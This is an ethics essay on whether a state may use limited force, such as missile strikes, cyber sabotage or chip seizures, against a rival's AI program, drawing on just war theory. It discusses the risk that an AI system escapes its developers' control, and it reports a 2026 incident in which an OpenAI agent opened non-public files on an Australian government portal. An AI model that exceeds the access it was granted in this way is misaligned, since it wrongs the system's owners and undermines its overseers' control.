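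The exception for a flawed process is hard to limit in a dispute between great powers. If B is a permanent member of the Council, it will veto any measure against its own program, and A will say that the veto makes the process flawed. A has a point, because B would be judging its own case. But if the target's veto always triggers the exception, the approval rule never restrains A against the rivals it would be most destructive to fight.

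Under the second answer, a partial remedy would be to require A to win broad support from states allied with neither A nor B. This would be far harder than persuading A's own cabinet, and B could not block it alone.

### Frowe's objection

The British philosopher Helen Frowe thinks separate rules for limited force are unnecessary. In *On the Redundancy of Jus ad Vim* (2016), she argued that the case for them rests largely on an implausible understanding of jus ad bellum, and that the ordinary tests of jus ad bellum already permit and restrict limited force as they should. She rejects the second of the four steps, which the third and fourth depend on.

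Frowe also argues that just war theory can already judge an intervention whose justification changes over time. NATO's operation in Libya in 2011 began as a no-fly zone to protect civilians and grew into an attempt to overthrow the government. Brunstetter and Megan Braun cited the political theorist James Pattison as saying that just war theory lacks the concepts for an intervention that is permissible at first and becomes doubtful later. According to Frowe's notes to *On the Redundancy of Jus ad Vim*, Pattison told her that they had misunderstood him. He and Frowe both hold that jus ad bellum continues to apply after a war begins, so a war that becomes disproportionate to its just cause becomes unjust, even if it was just at the start.

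Frowe also argued that proportionality already covers escalation. Suppose a strike would kill 30 people and have a 2 percent chance of starting a war that would kill 100,000. The risk of war adds 2,000 expected deaths (0.02 × 100,000), so the expected total is about 2,030. Proportionality requires comparing that total, not just the first 30 deaths, with the good the strike would do. A separate escalation test changes a verdict only if it can forbid a strike that passes this comparison.

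Her third argument is that Brunstetter and Megan Braun credited limited force with an advantage in discrimination, the rule against aiming at civilians, when the advantage of precise weapons is in proportionality. A drone that kills fewer bystanders than a bomber would is more proportionate, but it is no more discriminate if the bomber's crew would also have aimed only at combatants.

Jus ad bellum can also resolve Walzer's worry that the requirement of last resort would rule out limited force as an alternative to war. A state only has to consider measures less harmful than the act it proposes. Before bombing a radar station, a government has to consider protests, sanctions and jamming the radar, but not invasion, which is more harmful. The same rule is therefore less demanding for milder acts.

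Shawn Kaplan makes some of the same points in *Force Short of War in Modern Conflict*, a 2019 collection that reprints Frowe's article. His chapter asks whether new jus ad vim principles are needed. He thinks proportionality already includes the danger of escalation. He also thinks Brunstetter has not shown that the ethics of policing cannot cover limited force, since a state might act as a kind of law enforcer abroad without anyone's permission.

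Kaplan's alternative would probably be stricter on State A than either set of rules. Police act against people who break the law or are about to, and B's program is not in itself unlawful. Bombing a laboratory because of what its owners might do with a future invention is nothing like ordinary policing, such as seizing chips smuggled through A's own port.

### The rejoinder and the reply

Brunstetter (2016), writing without Megan Braun, replied in *Jus ad Vim* and argued that the disagreement comes from two views of the ethics of war. Frowe is a revisionist, which means she judges killing in war by the same principles as killing anywhere else. A philosopher who rejects special rules for war will also see no need for special rules for limited force.

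Brunstetter starts from how states behave and argue. They apply law enforcement standards in peacetime and the laws of war in wartime, and he thinks the American drone campaigns fit neither. The US government defended those killings in the language of just war, which he found deeply troubling. He asked whether limited force in this gray area follows a different morality and, if so, what it is.

In a reply posted below *Jus ad Vim* on the journal's website, Frowe wrote that none of her objections depends on revisionism, which she had not mentioned. Traditional theorists also apply jus ad bellum throughout a conflict and count escalation as a harm. She thinks Brunstetter confuses law with morality when he discusses the gray area. Lawyers may have failed to provide for some kinds of force, but moral principles could still apply to them.

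Frowe has the stronger case in this exchange on the main point. Coady, who is not a revisionist, also sees no need for a second theory. He fears that a more permissive theory would lead states to use force more often, and he thinks every resort to political violence should be genuinely reluctant. Brunstetter said little about the particular arguments. One can accept all of them and still believe, as Walzer does, that war has its own morality.

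His concern with practice still has some value. Officials who include the risk of war in one large calculation may give it too little attention, especially if they are eager to act. A separate line on a checklist makes them write down an estimate that others can challenge, which is a good reason to examine escalation separately even if doing so adds nothing new to the theory.

Shannon Ford (2022), in a conference paper also called *Jus Ad Vim*, criticizes both Brunstetter, for applying the idea too broadly to people outside the military, and Frowe, for ignoring legitimate authority. Ford grounds the right to use military force in the responsibility that a political authority gives to its military institutions. This matters for sabotage because intelligence agencies often carry it out. If Ford is right, A cannot justify a cyber operation by its effects alone, but must also show that the people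 running it have proper authority and answer to someone for what they do.

### Brunstetter's fuller theory

Brunstetter developed his position in *Just and Unjust Uses of Limited Force* (2021). He begins with the aftermath, asking what limited force can realistically achieve. His answer is a "truncated" victory, which leaves the world somewhat safer without putting everything right. A state may combine limited force with diplomacy to restore a modest degree of order, or use it in urgent circumstances to contain a threat. He derives his rules for when and how to use limited force from these aims.

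Brunstetter's book also includes what he calls the Rubicon assessment, after the river Julius Caesar crossed to begin a civil war. A government that chooses limited force also decides to rule out war. According to The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Just and Unjust Uses of Limited Force*, Brunstetter also accepts a punitive response meant to teach a state that its misbehavior will have consequences. The reviewer reads the theory as making escalation immoral, even to a just war, unless the war would prevent a mass humanitarian catastrophe.

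If that reading is right, the theory contains a rule that jus ad bellum does not. A war could pass all six traditional tests and still be wrong for a state that had started with limited force. It seems odd that a state entitled to go to war over some wrong should lose that right by trying a few missiles first. A defender could reply that ruling out war in advance makes a government more careful with its first strike, because it would take bigger risks if it could still go to war. But this defends the rule only as a useful policy, which a government might have good reason to abandon if its enemy did something much worse.

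### Limited force in the older tradition

Christian Braun also thinks separate rules are redundant, but for different reasons from Frowe's. In *Limited Force and the Fight for the Just War Tradition* (2023) he goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who wrote in the thirteenth century. Aquinas thought of war as a series of acts of force, each just or unjust, whereas modern lawyers treat it as a condition between states that brings special rules into effect. His tests of authority, just cause and right intention applied whether a ruler sent a raiding party or an army against another community.

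On this account, Walzer created the problem that jus ad vim was supposed to solve. He based his theory of war on modern international law, which respects borders and emphasizes self-defense, so it had little to offer a state facing a smaller wrong, and he needed a second, more permissive theory. Christian Braun thinks the older tests could have handled such wrongs, although theorists still have to work out how those tests apply to limited force today.

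Christian Braun does not accept Frowe's wider outlook. Aquinas distinguished a ruler's public use of force from a private person's self-defense and did not think the same principles governed both. Braun also sees parts of Frowe's critique as a product of her revisionism.

Unlike most modern theories, the older tradition accepts punishment as a cause for using force. Aquinas thought force could restore justice after a wrong, for example by punishing an evildoer or recovering stolen goods. Christian Braun doubts that punishment can justify a large war but thinks it might justify limited force. This argument does little to justify force by A, because A fears something B has not yet done.

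His method also poses a practical problem because it relies on detailed historical cases. He left cyber operations out of the book partly because there were too few cases, and anyone applying his method to the sabotage of an AI program would have even fewer.

### A smaller cause or a different rule

People on both sides of this dispute often confuse two meanings of "limited force needs less justification than war." One is that a smaller harm needs a smaller cause, which concerns how much good an act has to do. The other is that limited force falls under different rules, and those rules could change what kinds of good can justify it.

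The philosopher Thomas Hurka writes in *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014) that a war with the best overall outcome can still be wrong if it lacks a just cause. A just cause requires the war to produce one of a few types of good, such as resisting aggression or preventing genocide. The war is proportionate only if that good is also large enough.

Suppose a government wants to destroy a cheap, unmanned radio mast across the border because it spoils television reception for millions of its citizens. Nobody would get hurt, but the attack would still be wrong, because better television is the wrong type of reason for damaging another country's property. An attack that does less harm needs to do less good to be justified, but it still needs a just cause.

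Frowe can accept the first claim without the second. If proportionality weighs harm against good, less harm needs less good to justify it, so no new theory is necessary. Brunstetter needs the second claim, at least for causes that jus ad bellum would exclude.

He could reply that the list of acceptable causes for war may be so short only because war kills people. A parking offense justifies towing a car but not shooting the driver, so the list of acceptable reasons seems to grow as the harm shrinks. But one principle can explain both judgments, since the driver is liable to lose the use of the car for a day but not to lose his life. A theorist who asks what each person is liable to will accept more causes for milder acts while using a single set of rules.

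Much of the dispute therefore disappears once the rules of war allow for degrees of liability. The remaining disagreement is about causes for which nobody is liable to any force, such as making an example of one state to frighten others. Someone who wants to use limited force for such a cause has to defend the cause itself, and pointing out that the force is limited isn't enough.

### The strikes on Syria that did not happen

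In 2013 the Syrian government was accused of using chemical weapons, and President Obama proposed missile strikes in response. American planners reportedly had fewer than 50 targets, and Obama ruled out ground troops. *Syria and the Just Use of Force Short of War* (Brunstetter 2013) applied the new rules for limited force to the proposal while it was still in the news.

He found the cause arguable. Enforcing the norm against chemical weapons is not a traditional just cause for war, but it might be one for limited strikes if limited force allows a broader reading of self-defense. The strikes might also weaken the Syrian forces, protect civilians and deter other governments.

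Brunstetter then considered how the strikes might escalate the conflict. A cornered Bashar al-Assad might use more chemical weapons, American troops might have to secure the stockpiles, and Hezbollah and Iran might fire missiles at Israel. The violence had already spread to Lebanon, Turkey and Israel, and he thought a regional war so likely that the strikes would be unjustified. He also thought they had become unnecessary, because the United States and Russia had just agreed on a plan to dismantle Syria's chemical weapons. In his view, limited force might be justified with Security Council approval if Assad used such weapons again.

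Frowe's method would very probably lead to the same conclusion. Protecting Syrians from poison gas is defense of others, which is a just cause under the traditional rules. But the strikes would be disproportionate, because they would likely start a regional war that did far more harm than the strikes could prevent. They would also fail the test of last resort, since the agreement with Russia was a milder way to achieve the same end.

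Brunstetter's reasoning was closer to Frowe's than his theory suggests. He wrote that decision-makers must balance the benefits of the strikes against the predicted consequences of escalation, which is a proportionality judgment. He did not need a separate rule that forbids strikes above some probability of war, whatever their benefits.

The two approaches could lead to different conclusions about just cause if the strikes carried almost no risk of war, Russia had offered no agreement, and the strikes would protect no Syrians but might discourage some other government from using gas years later. Brunstetter's broader reading of just cause might permit them. A theorist using the traditional list would have to decide whether such a distant benefit counts as defending anyone, and many would say it does not.

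Christian Braun's view of the same episode confirms that the choice of framework doesn't settle much. He agrees with Frowe that separate rules are redundant, but writes that Obama's strikes would have been illegal and arguably still right. He says much the same of the limited strikes President Trump ordered in 2017, after Syrian forces again used chemical weapons. The Council had not approved those either, so by Brunstetter's 2013 standard they would have needed one of his exceptions.

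Brunstetter was troubled that the agreement with Russia came about partly because the United States had credibly threatened strikes that he thought it would be wrong to carry out. He called this a risky game and worried about the precedent. Supporters of MAIM have the same problem if threats of sabotage keep the peace but the sabotage itself would be unjustified.

### What the choice changes for State A

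Suppose first that B has done nothing to A except build its AI program. Neither set of rules clearly treats this as a wrong. Brunstetter and Megan Braun allowed for threats involving weapons of mass destruction, but they usually required an imminent threat before a state turned to limited force. Frowe would require a just cause too. Under either set of rules, A has to show that the danger from B's program is the kind of threat that justifies force.

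The choice should matter least for the missile strike. If the strike is likely to start a war, the 2013 rules require it to meet the stricter standard for war, which Frowe would have applied from the start. The 2021 theory could give a different answer in one situation, when the strike would avert an enormous danger. Proportionality might then permit it despite a substantial risk of war, while a government that had taken the Rubicon assessment seriously would have to refuse. A could still reply that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be a humanitarian catastrophe, the one exception The Strategy Bridge describes.

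For the cyber operation, separate rules could be less convenient than A's officials expect. Pausing the training run might hurt nobody, so a modest good could justify it under either set of rules. But Brunstetter and Megan Braun would normally require approval from the Security Council, and A could hardly seek that without revealing its plan to B. A would have to claim an exception for secret operations, and the secrecy would prevent other states from checking whether A deserved it. Under jus ad bellum, A's own government could count as a legitimate authority, if the people entitled to make the decision had made it.

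The choice between the two sets of rules is most likely to change the verdict on seizing the chips. If A takes the chips in its own port, neither set adds much to customs law. Suppose instead that A's navy would have to board a ship at sea, and that B's agents had earlier stolen the files of A's best model. This theft is far too small a wrong to justify war. On a strict traditional list of just causes, it does not justify any armed force, so A may not board the ship. Brunstetter's rules might permit the boarding, since he and Megan Braun accept some wrongs against a state's interests as causes for limited force. Someone who applies a single set of rules but allows for degrees of liability could also permit it, by arguing that B's government is liable to lose some chips even though nobody on the ship is liable to be killed.

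A's reason for seizing the chips would still have to be the theft. If its real purpose is to slow B's program, the theft is only a pretext, and A must again argue that the program itself gives it a just cause.

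## Deciding whether a rival's AI program gives a just cause

If the stolen model files are only a pretext, State A has to defend its measures by the danger State B's program itself poses. B has not attacked anyone, and its system might be less capable than expected. To have a just cause, A has to show either that the program is already a serious enough threat or that B does wrong by building it.

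### Why the cause would usually be preventive

*Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook on the law on the use of force, defines preventive self-defense as force meant to stop a serious future attack whose time and place are unknown. Force may also count as preventive if there is no credible evidence that the other side has the capacity and the intent to attack. All three of A's measures fit this description, because B doesn't have the system yet and A can only guess what B would do with it.

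A state that believes a superintelligence would give B a decisive military advantage, and wants to stop it by force, more or less has to strike before the system exists. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that if other states could still deter B after it had finished, the system would not have given B such an advantage. They call this early strike preemptive, but nobody has ordered the attack it is supposed to prevent, and perhaps nobody ever will.

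The law does little to help A. Israel attacked Iran in June 2025 to prevent a future nuclear threat, and some commentators described the attack as preventive self-defense. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, noted that this reasoning does not fit the UN Charter.

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer rejects every attack that is merely preventive. He distinguishes soldiers in a plainly hostile army that is ready to attack from soldiers who may or may not pose a distant danger. He thinks a state that kills the second kind will always face the accusation that it made war on people who were doing nothing threatening. The accusation would be at least as serious if the state killed engineers adjusting a training run.

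In *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan calls the danger of pretexts perhaps the most compelling objection to preventive war. Once states accept a prediction of future aggression as a cause for war, each has more reason to fear its rivals and to strike before they do. Superintelligence makes such pretexts even easier to use, because outsiders can hardly check a claim about what an unbuilt system will do.

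### Walzer's three marks of a sufficient threat

Walzer does not require a state to wait until the enemy is about to fire. He allows it to strike first against a "sufficient threat", which has three marks:

- The other side has shown an intent to injure.
- It is preparing actively enough to make that intent a real danger.
- Waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, would greatly increase the risk.

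Walzer's main example is Israel's first strike against Egypt in June 1967. In the three weeks before, Egypt massed troops in the Sinai, expelled the UN force and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. President Nasser announced that if war came, Egypt's goal would be to destroy Israel. Israel relied on reservists it could not keep in uniform for long, while Egypt could leave its regular army on the border indefinitely. Walzer thinks Egypt probably did not mean to start the fighting, but he still calls the Israeli strike a clear case of legitimate anticipation.

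State A would have trouble showing the first mark. B's leaders may boast that they will lead the world in AI, but Walzer does not regard boastful ranting as a threat in itself. Katzke and Futerman quote a real statement that worried foreign officials might cite. In 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Officials in Beijing could reasonably dislike that statement, but it came from an executive, not a government, and seeking superiority is not the same as planning an attack. If B's president announced that B would use its system to depose A's government, that would be much closer to Nasser's speech.

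The second mark is doubtful too. Walzer thought Nasser's troop movements had no more limited purpose than endangering Israel. B, by contrast, could use its chips to train a dangerous system this month and to answer customers' questions the next. Walzer also does not count the military preparations of an ordinary arms race, unless they break a limit that the states have formally or tacitly agreed on. States have agreed on no such limit for AI training. A would have a stronger case if B started connecting the unfinished system to its weapons or rehearsing an attack on A's nuclear forces.

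A's best argument against waiting is that once AI systems do all the work of designing their successors, B's lead might grow too fast for A to do anything about it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call this stage an "intelligence recursion" and think that disruption would clearly be warranted if a rival reached it. But they also write that, according to most projections, superintelligence would come months to years after a recursion starts. If it takes years, A can wait and learn more, but if it takes only a few weeks, A might not notice in time.

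The change may also be gradual. Delaney notes that a state could increase its computing power a little at a time, so that no single step gives a rival the occasion to act. Israel could date the closing of the Straits of Tiran to May 22, 1967, but the rival may find no comparable date, even in hindsight.

So in the invented case, B's program has at most one of the three marks. A might reply that Walzer devised the marks for war, and that pausing a training run should require less.

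### Wider causes for limited force

Brunstetter intends his broader reading of just cause for force short of war. His 2021 book discusses the worry that this reading makes violence too easy to justify, known as the "permissiveness critique". In an earlier article, *From Jus ad Bellum to Jus ad Vim*, he and Megan Braun mention terrorism, humanitarian catastrophe, and the spread and use of weapons of mass destruction. They think the potential for serious human rights violations in such cases warrants some response, but not necessarily a full-scale war.

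B's program most resembles the spread of weapons of mass destruction, because in both cases a state may want to act before anyone uses the weapon. The program is not terrorism, and no catastrophe has happened yet. John W. Lango, a philosopher who favors abolishing weapons of mass destruction, argues that a state that has them or is trying to get them can give others a just cause for preventive war, but only if it is sufficiently threatening. He adds that the war must also pass the other just war tests. Under the threat condition, France has no cause to bomb British submarines merely because they carry nuclear missiles.

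AI also differs from nuclear weapons in important ways. A bomb has hardly any peaceful use, whereas B's program may be producing drugs and software that its citizens need. Almost every state without nuclear weapons has promised in a treaty not to acquire them, so a government that secretly builds one is usually breaking its word. The effects of a nuclear bomb on a city are well known, while experts disagree about what a superintelligence could do. On the other hand, an AI system might copy itself and escape its developers' control, which a bomb can't do.

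The comparison therefore supports A only if B's system would be as dangerous as a weapon of mass destruction and either B or the system itself is likely to cause that harm. A needs separate evidence for each of the two dangers it fears, domination by B and the escape of B's system.

### The threat that B will dominate A

Hendrycks and Khoja give the fullest argument for treating a bid for dominance as a just cause. They argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could keep developing new weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and might even become able to disable their nuclear forces. The rivals could not rely on promises of good behavior, just as Russia would not trust American assurances. They would therefore see the program as an imminent threat to their existence and act to survive. Three analysts at RAND had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive".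 Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this describes the pursuit of total dominance, which can be considered an act of war, and that threatening to sabotage it is self-defense.

Much of this argument is a prediction about how frightened governments will behave. Delaney estimates a chance of about 70 percent that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, but he notes that this expectation is not quite the same as its being true. The difference matters morally because, in Walzer's view, fear alone does not give a state the right to strike first. He considers Israel's fear just because Israel really was in danger and Nasser intended to endanger it.

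AGI may also turn out to be less useful for domination than its builders hope, as the CNAS report's summary warned. Katzke and Futerman say that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it brought an extremely fast leap in military capability and undermined nuclear deterrence. If the gains came gradually, other states could build their own systems and keep up. Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could easily defeat nuclear deterrence, since governments can keep the computers that control their weapons off outside networks. An attempt to disable all the missiles at once might leave dozens of warheads ready to fire.

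These doubts don't show that domination is impossible. But A's argument is strongest if a sudden leap follows years of ordinary progress, and that is the scenario A's intelligence service is least likely to foresee.

The word "existential" can mislead officials here. Arnold (2025) observes in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that in national security the word can mean that a country loses its powers, which is bad but not as bad as human extinction. If B's companies capture A's markets, A loses influence, but if B's army can dictate who governs A, A has lost its political independence, which Walzer counts among the things a state may fight to protect. Evidence that A will lose influence does not show that it will lose its independence.

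Hendrycks and Khoja might answer that B's present intentions are irrelevant, because B could change its mind once it has overwhelming power. Delaney similarly argues that the United States could hardly make any promise in advance that would bind it once it had such power. This is a real problem for A, but it doesn't show that B has done wrong. A powerful state can never fully guarantee its future conduct to weaker neighbors, but that doesn't give them a right to blow up its factories. A also needs evidence of what B is likely to do with the power, such as war plans, a history of invasions or a declared wish to rule A.

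### The symmetry objection

If A also has an advanced AI program, B can make the same legal argument against A. According to Delaney, the strategic logic applies to any pair of rivals, and Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage an American program because Russia cannot otherwise compete. Katzke and Futerman likewise argue that if superintelligence could break deterrence, it would be rational for China and Russia to see an American project as a threat to their survival. A rule permitting sabotage of any program that might lead to dominance would therefore apply first to the leading program, which may well be A's.

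One could accept this result. Hendrycks and Khoja more or less do, since they recommend a system in which rival programs stay visible and vulnerable to each other. That is coherent as a description of deterrence, but as an account of just cause it has the awkward consequence that A would have to admit that B may justly wreck A's data centers, which few governments that like the argument will tell their own engineers.

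A could instead point to a relevant difference between the two sides. For example, A may be a democracy that has never invaded anyone, while B's government has invaded two neighbors. Outsiders should not dismiss such facts as prejudice. But they are evidence about B's intentions, so A would no longer be arguing that a rival's capability alone gives a just cause. B's government could probably also cite misdeeds by A.

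A can also distinguish its case from B's by no longer training more powerful systems and letting inspectors confirm this. B can then no longer use the same argument to attack A. Katzke and Futerman think states might accept such terms because they see the race as a trust dilemma, in which both sides prefer mutual restraint and race only because they expect the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side gains by cheating whatever the other does. If A keeps training while it sabotages B's program, it undermines its claim that it is acting against a danger no state should create.

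### The threat that B will lose control

Symmetry is less of a problem for a state that fears an accident and is not building such systems itself. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a recursion would justifiably alarm even the builder's allies, since an escaped system would endanger them too. It would also harm B's own citizens.

Walzer's marks fit this danger badly because the first requires an intent to injure, and nobody intends to lose control of a superintelligence. McMahan's account of liability fits better. He imagines a careful driver whose well-maintained car, through a freak event, veers toward a pedestrian. The pedestrian can save himself only by killing her. McMahan thinks she is liable to be killed, even though she is not to blame, because she chose an activity she knew carried a small risk of killing someone. Many philosophers disagree with him about this case. If he is right, B's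 good intentions would not exempt it from liability, and B's leaders have less excuse than the driver if they go ahead with a project that many experts have called dangerous.

But the driver's car is already heading for the pedestrian, whereas B's system is unfinished and the accident might never happen. The example supports force when B has begun to lose control or is very close to it, but gives much weaker support for force two years earlier. A could answer that by then it would be too late, because people may be unable to stop a superintelligence once it has escaped. That is a serious reply, but it requires A to show that no later opportunity to act would be enough.

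States already live with the risk of foreign accidents that could cross borders. A government that worries about a neighbor's nuclear plant or virus laboratory normally asks for information and better safeguards, and it would need very strong evidence of an approaching disaster before it considered sabotage. Superintelligence may be far more dangerous than any virus, but A has to argue that from evidence about B's system rather than from a general fear of AI.

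The evidence for the two threats also partly conflicts. If B's engineers make a breakthrough in keeping AI systems obedient, loss of control becomes less likely, but deliberate domination becomes more likely, since B's government would have a tool that follows orders. If B is careless, the reverse is true. A's officials should therefore not treat every alarming report as evidence of a single threat, because the same system cannot be perfectly obedient and out of control at once.

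### What A can observe and what its numbers prove

Arnold argues that governments will find it hard to judge how close a rival is to superintelligence. They can count chips and data centers, but better algorithms or more efficient learning from data may matter just as much. His example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025, partly because DeepSeek needed much less infrastructure than American companies. Progress might also come in bursts too quick for spies to report, and many laboratories may share the work. Each government also has a reason to hide its progress or spread false information about it.

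A state can misjudge a rival's program in either direction. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares to sabotage a program that is really a national cloud computing service. In the opposite case, it misses a new model design and does nothing. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but blame the race for superintelligence rather than their proposal. That may be a fair defense of their strategy, but A still needs to know enough about its rival's program to have a just cause.

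Suppose A's analysts think B's program has a 10 percent chance of ending in a disaster that would kill 10 million people. The expected number of deaths is then 1 million. If the true chance is 2 percent, the expected number falls to 200,000. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the analysts have no past cases to show whether 10 percent or 2 percent is closer to the truth.

An expected figure can hide how often A would be wrong. Of 100 programs that look exactly like B's from outside, 90 would not end in disaster if the risk were 10 percent, and 98 would not if it were 2 percent. A rule that permitted force against every program that looked like this would usually permit it against one that would not have killed anyone.

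Some theorists would still allow force at such odds. McMahan imagines a man whose deliberation about a murder raises his potential victim's risk of death from almost nothing to 10 percent. If nobody can stop the man later, McMahan thinks he is already liable to be killed, since an innocent person should not have to bear that risk for his sake. But the man is considering murder, and he is the one who would be killed. A faces the same 10 percent risk from a rival that may have no wrongful plan, and A's missiles would mostly hit people who had no part in the rival's decisions.

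When the people harmed are not liable, A must show that the harm prevents a much greater evil, which McMahan calls a necessity justification. He thinks this would rarely justify a preventive war, because the deaths in the war are almost certain while the deaths it prevents are speculative. Only a nearly apocalyptic danger would be great enough to justify the war after being discounted for uncertainty. Those who fear superintelligence say it poses such a danger. Limited force should kill far fewer people than a war, so the danger would not have to be quite so great to justify it.

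The size of the danger alone does not give A a just cause. If a disaster would kill 10 million people, even a one in 10,000 chance of it gives 1,000 expected deaths, more than many missile strikes would cause. If that were enough, A would have a just cause against almost any large AI program, including its own. Expected deaths matter later, when A weighs harm against benefit. To establish a just cause, A also needs credible evidence about B's system and a reason why B must bear the harm done to protect A.

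Secrecy makes it harder to decide who is responsible for a mistake. McMahan suggests that soldiers who knowingly make themselves look dangerous may have less ground for complaint if someone attacks them on reasonable evidence. The same could apply to B's government if it refuses every inspection and lies about its progress, but hardly to a technician who had no say in either decision. A is also a poor judge of B's secrecy if it keeps its own program just as secret.

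### Engineers and company staff

McMahan argues that if a government is secretly planning an unjust war, its soldiers can be liable to attack before the war starts, even if they know nothing of the plan. This holds only if they chose to join the army knowing that armies sometimes fight unjust wars, and are likely to obey the order to fight. He did not discuss AI companies, and his conditions only partly apply to them.

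Engineers choose their jobs too, usually more freely than soldiers do. But if the danger is that B dominates A, the engineers are several steps away from any attack. B's government would have to decide to use the system against A, and its armed forces would probably have to carry that out. The engineers have sworn no oath to fight, and many might resign if they learned of such a plan.

If the danger is an accident, the work of the program's staff can lead to harm without anyone making a further decision. A lead researcher who pushes a reckless training run forward is quite like McMahan's driver, and has a better idea of the risks, but the electrician who maintains the cooling system is not like the driver. It would be absurd to treat a guard or a cleaner as liable to be killed because a computer in the next room may one day cause terrible harm.

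Safety researchers are a harder case. Suppose one joins B's program because she believes she can make it less dangerous. If she succeeds, she doesn't contribute to the threat. But if her work speeds the program toward disaster, McMahan's theory implies that she may still be liable to defensive harm, even though she is not to blame, because she had good reasons for joining. Many readers will see this as an objection to the theory, and some philosophers he cites think that a person who acts reasonably on the evidence cannot be liable to such harm.

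A person is liable only to harm that is necessary and proportionate. A reckless lead researcher might be liable to lose her computer, her job or access to a shipment of chips without being liable to be killed. If A can stop the training run by pausing some machines, killing her is unnecessary, so she is not liable to it. Delaney ranks actions that China might take against an American program by severity, and places frequent assassinations of researchers below conventional missile strikes. That may be right about how strongly a government would react. But a campaign of assassinations could be morally far worse than one missile that hits an empty building, because A would be choosing people to kill one by one, and most of them would have done nothing to deserve or invite it.

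The executives and officials who choose to take the risk are the most plausible candidates for liability, but they are also the people a strike on a data center is least likely to hit.

### How a ban on dangerous training would change the cause

In a March 2023 TIME essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs. He believes that building superhuman AI by present methods would most likely kill everyone. He wrote that governments should therefore be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, even in a country that had not agreed to the moratorium.

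MIRI's technical governance team later set out a more institutional version in its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). The team recommends that states build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor dangerous AI work and stop it on demand. States could then agree on a "Halt", a global moratorium that might last decades, until researchers were justifiably confident that they could continue safely. The team rates the risk of war as low under such an agreement and high if states instead restrain one another by threatening sabotage. These ratings come from advocates of the agreement, and the low one presumably depends on states complying with it.

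A ban would supply the agreed limit that A's case now lacks. Walzer does not count ordinary arms-race preparation as a threat unless it breaks such a limit. If B signed the ban and then secretly trained a forbidden system, it would break a promise that other states had relied on when they gave up their own programs. That breach would also be the prior wrong A needs to take lawful countermeasures short of force. Because the ban would bind A too, B could not accuse A of claiming a privilege for itself.

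Inspectors could also reduce the problem of observation. They might establish whether B's new building houses a cloud computing service. If B expelled them, A would have evidence beyond satellite photographs, though the expulsion would not prove that B was conducting a dangerous training run.

Yudkowsky's willingness to strike a country that never joined the treaty is harder to justify. Such a country has broken no promise, and two or three powerful states cannot make its research wrongful just by signing a treaty against it. If nearly every state had joined, the outsider might have a duty not to endanger them, but that duty would come from the danger, not the treaty. Those who wanted to strike would still have to prove the danger, as A must now.

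Not every violation of a ban would be a just cause for force. Suppose the ban limits computing power and B exceeds the limit by 3 percent while training a weather model. B has broken the rule but endangered nobody. A ban could also be unfair, for example if A had written it to take effect the day after A finished its own system. A breach gives A a just cause only if the rule is fair enough to deserve obedience and the breach creates a serious danger.

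### A wrong that has already happened

A state might also claim a just cause based on something a rival's AI has already done, rather than on a future threat. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out computer tasks with little supervision) opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. Nobody appears to have proposed responding with force, and just war theorists do not seem to have discussed the case, but their tests give a fairly clear answer on whether force would be justified.

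Opening the files without permission would wrong Australia, but much less seriously than the attack on an embassy that Brunstetter and Megan Braun had in mind as a cause for limited force. If nobody ordered the agent to do it, the incident shows no hostile intent by OpenAI, and still less by the United States. Walzer warns against concluding too quickly that a state wants war, even from violent hostile acts short of war, and this act involved no violence.

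Australia could reasonably block the agent, demand an explanation, require OpenAI to delete any copies and pay for repairs, and restrict the company's services until it fixed the fault. OpenAI is plausibly liable to all of these measures. A cyber operation that shut down one of its data centers would be out of proportion to the wrong, and would harm many customers and workers who had nothing to do with the files.

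The verdict should be the same if an agent from B's program opened files on a government portal in A. A would be justified in responding to the intrusion, but not in destroying a data center because it already feared B's next model. Some of A's officials would still be tempted to treat the intrusion as the cause they had been waiting for.

The incident would still be weak evidence about the risk of losing control. A developer whose agents stray into government systems does not fully control them, but an agent that opens a few files is very far from one that can kill 10 million people. A's analysts might raise their estimate of the risk slightly, and they should raise it by the same amount for A's own program if A's agents do the same thing.

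## Checking that force would work and that nothing milder would

Suppose State A has strong evidence that State B's system is dangerous, and that B's leaders know this and are continuing anyway. A would then have a just cause, but it would still have to show that its chosen measure would make a disaster less likely and that no less harmful measure would work as well. Just war theorists call these tests probability of success and last resort, and a frightened government is likely to rush through both.

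### Comparing force with the alternatives

In *Proportionality and Necessity*, Hurka treats last resort as a comparison between options. For each option, a government subtracts the harms from the benefits, and it may use force only if force comes out better than every alternative. This avoids the problem with reading last resort as a requirement to try everything else first, which a government could never meet because diplomats can always hold another meeting.

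An alternative can be preferable to force even if it achieves less. If inspections would remove most of a danger without killing anyone, a government may bomb only if the further reduction in danger justifies the deaths bombing would cause. Many critics of the 2003 invasion of Iraq argued that UN inspections could be as effective as war at eliminating any weapons Saddam Hussein had.

Alternatives to force can also do harm. Hurka notes that if a state tries to reverse an aggression by diplomacy and fails, the aggressor may use the time to strengthen its army, making the eventual war bloodier. A's officials could fairly say that six months of talks would give B six more months of AI training. But they would have to estimate how much danger the delay adds rather than assume that any delay would be fatal.

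Some theorists set a stricter test, which requires a state to actually try every peaceful option that has a reasonable chance of success, and to give it a reasonable amount of time. This guards against governments that overrate force and underrate diplomacy, but it could rule out force altogether if B might finish its system before the talks end. Hurka's version suits A's problem better, provided that someone outside the war-planning staff makes the estimates.

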